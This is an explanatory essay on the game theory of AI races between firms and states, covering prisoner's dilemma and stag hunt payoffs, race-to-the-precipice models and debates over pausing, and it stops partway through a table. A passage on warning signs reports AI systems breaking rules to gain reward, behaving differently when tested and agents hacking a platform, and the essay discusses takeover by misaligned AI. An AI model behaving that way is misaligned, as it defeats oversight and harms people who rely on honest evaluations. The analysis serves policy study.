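# How self-interest and faster AI progress could move firms and governments toward collaboration

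## Shared risk and the basic games between rivals

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI systems, and each wants to get ahead of the others. Governments increasingly see this contest as a matter of national strength. Yet the heads of several of these companies warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Such a catastrophe would also harm the competitors of whoever caused it, so even rivals who agree on little else share an interest in preventing one. The question is when that interest is strong enough for them to cooperate voluntarily.

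The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the most advanced development so that safety research can keep up. The heads of other American AI firms soon backed the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The obstacle, they write, is that a firm may expect a rival to press ahead as soon as it slows down. In this debate, racing means developing AI as fast as possible whatever rivals do. Collaboration means any joint restraint or joint safety work between rivals, from sharing findings about a dangerous flaw to agreeing to halt some kind of development (a moratorium).

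### The danger as an external cost

Economists call harm an external cost when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a factory owner keeps the profit while the neighbours breathe the smoke, so the factory emits more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay for the damage. The danger from AI is similar, except that the developer bears part of it. A developer that moves fast keeps the profit from doing so, but a disaster could ruin it as well as harm its rivals and everybody else. A danger that one actor's conduct creates for all actors, including itself, is called a shared risk.

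Most of the harm from an AI disaster would probably fall on people outside the firm responsible, and markets do little to make the firm bear it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, notes that firms have less reason to pay for prevention when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) emphasizes liability. As the damages that firms expect to pay approach zero, so does their reason to spend more than the bare minimum on checking the AI agents they deploy. Higher liability makes firms bear more of the harm they cause, but a firm bankrupted by a disaster cannot pay damages.

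*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose systems and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These groups are not the ones most exposed to the harm. Other dangerous industries have the same split. Airline passengers, for example, depend on aircraft engineers for their safety, but aviation has mandatory standards and enforcement to protect them, which AI mostly still lacks.

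Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms are purely self-interested and ignore harm to bystanders. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and the firms count no other loss. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms that cared about the wider damage would be easier to restrain. An analysis of selfish firms therefore covers the hard case, in which only the prospect of its own ruin holds a firm back.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

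Game theorists describe such a situation by listing each player's options and assigning each player a payoff for every combination of choices, a number that measures how good the result is for that player. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing course alone. This makes an equilibrium stable, but it may not be good for anyone.

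In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. The mathematician Albert Tucker later gave it the story of two suspects, interrogated separately, who are each better off betraying the other, so the only equilibrium is mutual betrayal. In a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if the other races. This gives two equilibria, and which one the sides reach depends on what each expects of the other. In a third game, sometimes called Harmony, restraint is best whatever the other side does, so no treaty is needed.

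Much of the argument about AI is over which of these games the rivals are playing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do) as a prisoner's dilemma, then dispute it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt). Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that speed is clearly good even for a selfish actor.

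These games may be more closely related than they sound, because changing a single number can turn the same situation into each of them in turn.

### One example, four games

In one example, two firms each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each earns 1. Without a disaster, a firm that races alone earns 2 and its rival earns 0.5, while two firms that both race earn 1.2 each. But each firm that races has an independent chance p of causing a disaster, which leaves both firms with 0.

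If only one side races, the chance of escaping disaster is 1 − p, so the racer expects a payoff of 2(1 − p) and the pauser 0.5(1 − p). If both race, they escape only if neither causes a disaster, so each expects 1.2(1 − p)².

| The firm | Its rival | Firm's expected payoff | p = 0.3 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pauses | pauses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| races | pauses | 2(1 − p) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
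| pauses | races | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| races | races | 1.2(1 − p)² | 0.588 | 0.243 | 0.108 |

If its rival pauses, a firm does better by racing when 2(1 − p) > 1, which means p is below 0.5. If its rival races, the firm does better by racing when 1.2(1 − p)² > 0.5(1 − p), which means p is below about 0.58. The firms do better racing together than pausing together only when 1.2(1 − p)² > 1, which means p is below about 0.09.

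Below 0.09, then, each firm wants to race and is content for both to race. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this game, usually called Deadlock, in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of strategic scenarios for testing language models, and point out that it contains no dilemma. That is true for the two firms. At p = 0.05, each expects 1.083 from joint racing, slightly more than 1, even though the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is nearly 10%. Bystanders face the same risk, but they get none of the profit and have no say in the decision.

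When p is between 0.09 and 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.3, a firm earns 1.4 instead of 1 by racing against a rival that pauses, and 0.588 instead of 0.35 by racing against one that races. Both therefore race and earn 0.588 each, with a 51% chance of disaster. A firm that breaks a mutual pause gains 0.4, while its rival loses 0.65, which is the external cost of racing. When p is below 0.2, the combined payoff is highest if exactly one firm races, so a single owner of both would run one laboratory and idle the other. Cobben and colleagues check that mutual restraint gives the highest total in each of their prisoner's dilemmas, but in this game it does so only when p is above 0.2.

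The game is a stag hunt when p is between 0.5 and about 0.58. At p = 0.55, racing against a pausing rival yields 0.9, less than the 1 from pausing, so neither firm has a reason to break a mutual pause. But if the rival is racing, joining in yields 0.243 and holding back yields 0.225. How much trust a pause requires depends on p. At 0.55, a firm should pause unless it thinks its rival is at least 85% likely to race, but at 0.51 that threshold falls to about 32%. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) observes that an agreement in a stag hunt holds without punishment; the hard part is assuring each side that the other is keeping to it.

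When p is above 0.58, a firm does best to pause whatever its rival does. At p = 0.7, for example, a firm whose rival is racing gets 0.15 by pausing and 0.108 by racing too, because a second racer increases the risk to both.

### Does one more racer add danger?

The assumption that each racer adds its own risk matters because a firm is deterred only by the danger its own decision adds, not by the total. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the catastrophe instead enters every payoff in the same way, it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and players race however large the catastrophe is. The algebra is right. If a disaster struck with probability p no matter what the two firms did, every payoff in the example would shrink by the same factor, and racing would be as attractive relative to waiting at p = 0.99 as at zero.

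*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes an intermediate case, in which one country's acceleration is enough to impose the whole cost on both. With that assumption in the example, two racers are no more dangerous than one, and racing is always the best response to racing, since 1.2(1 − p) is greater than 0.5(1 − p) at any p below 1. The prisoner's dilemma now starts at a p of about 0.17, the stag hunt runs from 0.5 upward, and there is no longer a range in which pausing is best whatever the rival does. That range is also missing from the LessWrong post, for the related reason that only the winner's AI can do damage. Its author adds in the discussion that the range reappears if a loser's system can also cause the disaster.

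The right assumption depends on the disaster. If two firms both release systems that could help a bioterrorist, they roughly double the opportunities for an attack, and the example fits fairly well. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome and later ones hardly matter, the in-between version is closer. It's hard to see when the risk would be wholly independent of both rivals, unless several other developers are racing regardless.

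### Perceived danger and the size of the prize

The example treats p as a fact that both firms know, but real actors respond to the danger they perceive, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) stresses in its analysis of states. If the true figure is 0.7 and both firms believe it is 0.3, they both race, and the chance of disaster is 91%. If the firms disagree, one that believes 0.7 will pause whatever its rival does, and a rival that believes 0.3 will race past it. A firm that believes 0.55 would pause if its rival did, but if it knows that its rival believes 0.3, it expects the rival to race and races too. This is why Abraham and colleagues ask for common knowledge of the risks, so that each side knows the danger and knows that the other side knows it.

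*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. In the example, 10% falls just inside the prisoner's dilemma. That result deserves little weight, because the example assumes a disaster costs a firm only the 1 it would have earned by pausing, which is equal to its gain from winning alone. In general, a firm stops wanting to break a mutual pause once p exceeds the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from disaster. This threshold is 0.5 when the loss equals the gain, 0.1 when the loss is nine times the gain, and 0.01 when it is ninety-nine times the gain. The post treats ratios like these as plausible, since the disaster could mean extinction. One commenter replied that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may also see winning as a matter of life and death.

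AI progress raises the prize as well as the risk, because more capable systems earn more. Roussel and colleagues treat the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first to succeed is than the runner-up, as counteracting the fear of losing control. Suppose progress doubles the payoffs from racing in the example, to 4 for a lone racer and 2.4 each for two. At p = 0.55, a lone racer then expects 1.8, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Progress can therefore move rivals between these games in either direction, depending on whether the danger or the prize grows faster.

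Rivals also choose their pace more than once. At p = 0.3, a firm that breaks a mutual pause gains an extra 0.4 in that round, but its rival then races in every later round, leaving the firm with at most 0.588 per round instead of 1. If the firm cares enough about those later rounds, and neither side knows which round will be the last, the threat of future racing makes pausing the better choice today. Abraham and colleagues draw this result from the folk theorem in game theory.

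## Why faster AI progress might change what self-interest recommends

Faster progress changes the payoffs in these games, and it changes several of them at once. The argument that it will push rivals toward collaboration runs roughly as follows:

1. More capable AI is worth more, so winning matters more.
2. It can also do more damage, so each rival has more to fear from a careless competitor and from its own mistakes.
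3. Accidents and failed tests make the danger easier to see, and rivals who used to disagree about it now have the same evidence.
4. Each generation of AI costs more to build, so an agreed slowdown saves each rival more money.
5. At some point the danger and the cost outweigh the prize, and even a selfish actor prefers joint restraint to a race.

The costs are large. Sharpe (2025) notes in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* that hundreds of billions of dollars were already going into AI research and development in 2025. But the conclusion follows only if the danger and the cost grow faster than the gain from winning. Suppose a firm stops wanting to break a mutual pause once the probability of disaster reaches some threshold. If progress doubles both the firm's gain from winning and its loss from disaster, the threshold stays the same, and a rising danger will eventually exceed that threshold.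 If the gain grows fourfold while the loss only doubles, a threshold of 50% becomes 67%.

The loss includes everything the firm already has. A company that earns a lot from its existing AI should therefore be more cautious than one near bankruptcy, which has little to lose.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. In their terms, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work and defects if it does not. It can compete as hard as it likes on everything else. If p is the probability it assigns to its rival cooperating, it should cooperate when

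pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where a is its payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect.

| Condition | In the formula | Likely effect of faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | higher p | mostly harmful, because there is less time to build trust |
| Shared upside | higher a | helpful, if restraint delays the benefits without losing them |
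| Low exposure | higher b | harmful, because a firm that holds back alone loses more ground |
| Low advantage | lower c | unclear, because both the prize and the risk grow |
| Shared downside | lower d | helpful, because a joint race becomes more dangerous |

Faster AI progress most clearly favors collaboration by increasing the harm that all sides would suffer if a race went badly. A more dangerous race also makes cooperation easier to sustain in a repeated game, because returning to racing would be a worse punishment for defecting.

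Faster progress does the most harm by increasing the exposure of a firm that pauses alone. If the firm stops for six months while an equally capable rival carries on, the rival ends up about 1.4 times as capable when capabilities double every year, but four times as capable when they double every three months. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, observed in the discussion of Sharpe's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that a company whose models are months behind may lose money selling access to them while its competitors earn margins of 50%.

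How much a firm gains by defecting alone depends on how close its rivals are. Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to find cooperation harder, because a small speedup can decide who leads. A firm with a long lead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Very fast progress would probably widen the gaps between companies, so it might produce a leader that can slow down without being overtaken. But that leader might also be strong enough to undermine everyone else, which gives the others a reason to race before it becomes that strong.

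Trust between companies takes time to build. In a long contest, they can show good faith early and retaliate against cheating. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress makes the contest more like a game played only once. This weakens the incentives to show good faith and to retaliate. Trust is even harder to build when companies disagree about how great the danger is, because that disagreement can lead even a cautious company to race.

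The formula treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice that rivals can observe. In practice, companies can do more or less safety work, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. A company can also defect by accident if it doesn't foresee the effects of cutting safety spending.

### How much risk a single decision-maker would take

Even someone with no competitors might take a large risk with AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In both of his models, a single planner decides for everyone (Markus' Academy, 2023).

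In the simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a hazard rate of 1%, which is the chance per year that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. The planner chooses when to stop using AI. After that, consumption stays where it is and the danger ends. The value of a year of life is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, ū is a constant that reflects how good it is to be alive at all, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total never rises above ū.

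If one more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything, it is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, and a planner would stop AI development when it reaches ten.

| γ | Consumption when AI stops | Years of AI | Total risk accepted |
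|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 times | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The row for γ = 1.5 uses the same formula. According to the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, people's measured choices imply this value.

With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before life becomes valuable enough, relative to consumption, for the planner to stop. With a γ of 2, consumption only has to grow by 57%. Life today then has a utility of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it to 7, so even instant, infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Jones also considers a single gamble at the outset, with growth of 10% a year if it succeeds. The cutoff is again about 33% for logarithmic utility, and 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3.

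AI's effect on lifespan and the yearly danger it poses can matter more than γ. The cutoffs are much higher if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. A person who expected AI to double their remaining years, and who valued every year equally, would accept up to a 50% risk of dying now. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, a year of AI is worth having only while a year of life is worth less than five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so the planner never starts, whatever γ is.

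Even for a planner without rivals, the effect of faster progress therefore depends on how the hazard rate changes relative to the benefits. If growth and the hazard rate both double, the planner stops at the same level of consumption and accepts the same total risk, but gets there in half the time. If the hazard rate grows faster than the benefits, the planner stops earlier or never begins.

### Wealth and spending on safety

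Besides stopping, countries could reduce the danger by spending on prevention. Jones (2025) estimates what that would be worth in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

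In his full model, most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the danger from AI, even if nobody cares about future generations. Stanford GSB (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and reports that the best level of spending exceeds 20% of GDP in some scenarios. A selfish country could accept this reasoning. But if much of the danger comes from a rival's laboratories, domestic spending may do little to reduce it unless the rival also adopts the safety methods that spending produces.

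Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner reach a more hopeful result in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, a society can give up some consumption to lower its hazard rate. As it gets richer, it misses the lost consumption less and has a better future to protect, so it buys more safety. This effect can be strong. In Jones's formula with a γ of 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 times a year's consumption to 13 times.

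The hazard rate can therefore rise and then fall as technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Faster growth may raise the hazard rate for a while and still reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because society spends less time in the period when the rate is high.

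That is probably the best theoretical case for expecting progress to make people more careful. But it assumes that someone chooses safety policy for society as a whole, which competing firms don't do. The caution could also come too late, if AI becomes dangerous before it has made many people much richer.

### Disagreement about facts, or a coordination problem?

On 11 May 2025, in a comment on Sharpe's essay, Matthew Barnett used Jones's work to dispute that AI labs face a coordination problem. He argued that extinction would kill a lab's founders and wipe out billions of dollars in equity, while the main benefits, such as higher incomes and medical breakthroughs, would spread well beyond the first lab to succeed. Each lab therefore already weighs much of the good and harm it might do. In his view, if labs seem to be racing, it is because they estimate the benefits and dangers differently.

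Shulman replied that a lab counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors already create. If those competitors pose a 20% risk of catastrophe and speeding up would add two percentage points, the lab weighs only those two points against the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy. Its competitors then make the same calculation starting from 22%, and so on, until they all face a risk that none of them would have chosen. The least worried lab makes this worse by raising the level of risk from which the others start.

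Shulman is right that a shared danger does not remove the coordination problem, since firms in a prisoner's dilemma can agree on all the estimates and still race. But Barnett's argument explains part of how firms behave. A lab leader with logarithmic utility might accept a one-in-three risk even without competitors, and a treaty that removed the fear of competitors would not change that leader's mind.

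Barnett later agreed that a slight lead could make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, but he doubted that this made AI development much faster than would be best for society. His proposed test was that labs that want collective restraint but feel compelled to race would lobby for measures to slow everybody down, while moving as fast as they can in the meantime, and he knew of no such lobbying.

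By September 2026, several company heads were backing a slower pace. This counts against Barnett's position, but not decisively, because a public request is easy to make and may serve other ends. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that when AI company employees asked the government to step in, some critics wondered why they didn't just stop, and others suspected established firms of shutting out newcomers. The company heads' earlier silence was weak evidence too. Shulman expects most leaders who believe they are close to very powerful AI to want a year or two for testing at that point, which gives them little reason to lobby for slower progress years in advance.

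### The fear of losing to China

Governments have a reason to race that Jones's planner lacks, because they fear what a rival would do with the prize. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an influential series of essays, that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world depends on staying ahead of China. A year earlier the investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest single risk of the technology. *Against racing to AGI* quotes both men and breaks their position down into four assumptions:

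- Someone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- A rival is racing already, or will be.

Supporters of racing also respond to the safety objection by arguing that research on alignment, which means getting AI to act as its designers intend, may depend on having advanced systems to study and to help with the work. If so, slowing AI down also slows this research, and a pause improves safety less than it seems to.

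Aschenbrenner argues that a country well ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead for extra alignment work at the critical moment, while a country only weeks ahead cannot. Shulman does not recommend a race and favours an international agreement, but he thinks an early pause by the United States alone would let China catch up and leave both countries less room for caution later.

Another commenter on Sharpe's essay, who writes as Larks, listed three ways this could turn out to be wrong. China might pull so far ahead that it had time to spare, it might feel less hurry and pause too, or it might slow down without American leaders to copy. Shulman thought the first two were less likely. He thought the third was partly right, but still expected the gap to close.

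### Why racing may be a bad bet even for the winner

Katzke and Futerman argue that the power superintelligence might give a country is also a reason not to race for it. If superintelligence really would let one country dominate all others, its rivals have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leading project before it succeeds. The winner's citizens would also have to trust a government that no one could any longer restrain. On this view, progress can make racing less attractive because it makes winning more valuable, which increases the danger to any country seen trying to win.

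Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers for the United States: China might win, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They are cautious about the risk of preventive war, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible surge in one side's AI could alarm the other in the same way. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might also enter a war expecting to win.

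Losing control of AI would also endanger whoever wins the race. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment research, draw money and staff away from it, and encourage secrecy. They cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that AI could lead to catastrophe in five largely separate ways: takeover by a misaligned system, preventive war, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, a build-up of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If each had only a 3% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would still be about 14%.

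Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety needs a great deal to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either pressure China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. It would also have to want to slow down once it was ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares about alignment. This last objection seems the strongest, because a government with enough of a lead to be cautious may still choose not to be.

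Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear sign of such a goal in China's public statements or conduct. The US government hasn't raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China under certain conditions. China could still have a secret programme, but if it is not yet racing, American talk of a race could prompt it to start.

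*Against racing to AGI* concedes that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that each side can influence what the other does. Some cooperation may survive even if both sides race. No country gains from a rival losing control of superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share what it learns about alignment.

### Will growing danger make humanity rally?

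Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that if the probability of doom became high, all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent it, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the problem.

*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), replies that each group expects another to do the rallying. Policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry expect regulation to fix the problem. It cites an adviser who said in June 2025 that most of Congress did not believe the companies were really working on superintelligence. It also says Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", although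 in the podcast's transcript the sentence is a denial. The objection holds on either reading, because people who count on a rally have less reason to start one.

A rally also needs warning signs that come early enough and that people believe. Rendall and colleagues point to some that have already appeared, such as AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But leading systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result, so good test results may hide a growing danger. A few well-behaved systems might also make people complacent, which Rendall and colleagues compare to the way decades without nuclear war have made deterrence look permanently safe.

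Seeing the danger doesn't automatically stop anyone, either. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination so hard when four of the people in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. These four don't need a disaster to convince them, but each lacks a good reason to believe that the others would stop too, and a more frightening AI system does not by itself provide one.

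## Models in which each rival decides once

In the simplest formal models of an AI race, each rival makes one decision, without seeing the other's choice, and cannot revise it. These models leave out bargaining and retaliation, but researchers can use them to calculate how much danger self-interested rivals would accept and which features of the race raise or lower that amount.

### Choosing how careful to be

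Most of these models derive from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

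A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Some team always builds the AI, so the teams decide only how carefully to build it.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of ending up with a working AI. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

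s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader can be no safer than Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5. The laggard's expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 from losing. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The leader can be completely safe if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. If neither team has a lead, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

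To calculate the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum of µ (mu). When µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. For a µ of 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
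|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At a µ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is then 4.7% with two teams but 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

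Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, but AI progress may increase it. Enmity in this sense depends on how much a team loses when its rival wins, so it can rise as the technology becomes more powerful, even if the rivals like each other as much as before.

### Knowing where a rival stands

In every row of the table, teams that know more about capabilities are at least as likely to cause a disaster as teams that know less. A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, has little reason to give up safety. With two teams and a µ of 2, giving up ten percentage points of safety raises its chance of winning by only five points. It would have won half the time anyway, so the extra disasters cancel out the gain.

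A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. Since the stronger team wins, the race is dangerous only when both are weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, which can also occur between two strong teams. Raising the importance of capability (µ) therefore reduces the danger more when capabilities are private. With two teams and an enmity of 1, raising µ from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of disaster from 33% to 8% when capabilities are private, and from 42% to 23% when they are public.

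Public information can also lower the chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the chance is 56% with private information and 42% with public information, because a team that can see it is well behind has less reason to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case of knowing nothing, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's companies can compare one another's released models but not their unreleased ones, so they are somewhere between the private and public cases.

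Real races also involve luck, which this model lacks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it by giving the state with the lower score some chance of winning. That chance shrinks as the decisiveness of the race, m, rises. A state whose score is higher by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

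Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety does more to improve the odds of winning. It also determines whether openness helps. In the main example, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. When luck matters more and cutting corners no longer wins the race reliably, two states that know they are evenly matched soon become more careful. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength changes its behaviour more slowly.

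Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have prevented much of the rush. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans learned that they were close behind and sped up their own satellite programme. Each case was picked to fit one combination of secrecy and distance between the rivals, so the cases show how the model can be applied but don't test whether it is right.

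The atomic bomb shows decisiveness changing within a single race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists became secretive, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4% of US GDP. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress probably also believe that the race is decisive. If so, faster AI progress makes corner-cutting more tempting, and can turn openness about capabilities from a help into a danger. (Seeing whether a rival has actually stopped is a different kind of information.)

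In a variant of the model, the loser's safety level also affects the outcome, for instance because both states carry out dangerous tests. This makes the race more dangerous, because the two states share responsibility for a single danger, so each benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. In the earlier two-firm example, each racer added a separate danger, and the extra risk from a second racer could deter a firm from racing. A state that cares less about disaster also makes the race riskier, because it cuts corners and its more cautious rival then does the same.

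### Racing or pausing

In these models nobody can stop, and a disaster is never worse than seeing a hated rival succeed. Roussel and colleagues give two states a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and allow a catastrophe to be far worse than defeat. Their model uses four quantities:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the leader's advantage over the laggard, and is 0 when they are level.
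- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)** measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. At a C of 3, it is three times as bad.
- **Uncertainty (σ, sigma)** measures how much luck matters.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A state that races has a level of 0.85, so it causes a catastrophe in 15% of the cases where it wins. Racing also raises the state's score by 0.15.

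Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins, and σ affects only which side that is. σ is the inverse of decisiveness, m, in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10.

Suppose the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win and expects 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time and expects

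0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

When C is below about 1.6, this is more than 0.5, so both states race. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. When C is above 8.9, pausing is a state's best choice, whatever its rival does.

A capability gap makes a fourth outcome possible, in which only the leader pauses. The table applies the formulas to three sizes of gap, keeping W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

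| Capability gap | Both race (Preemption) | Either both race or both pause (Trust) | Only the leader pauses (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
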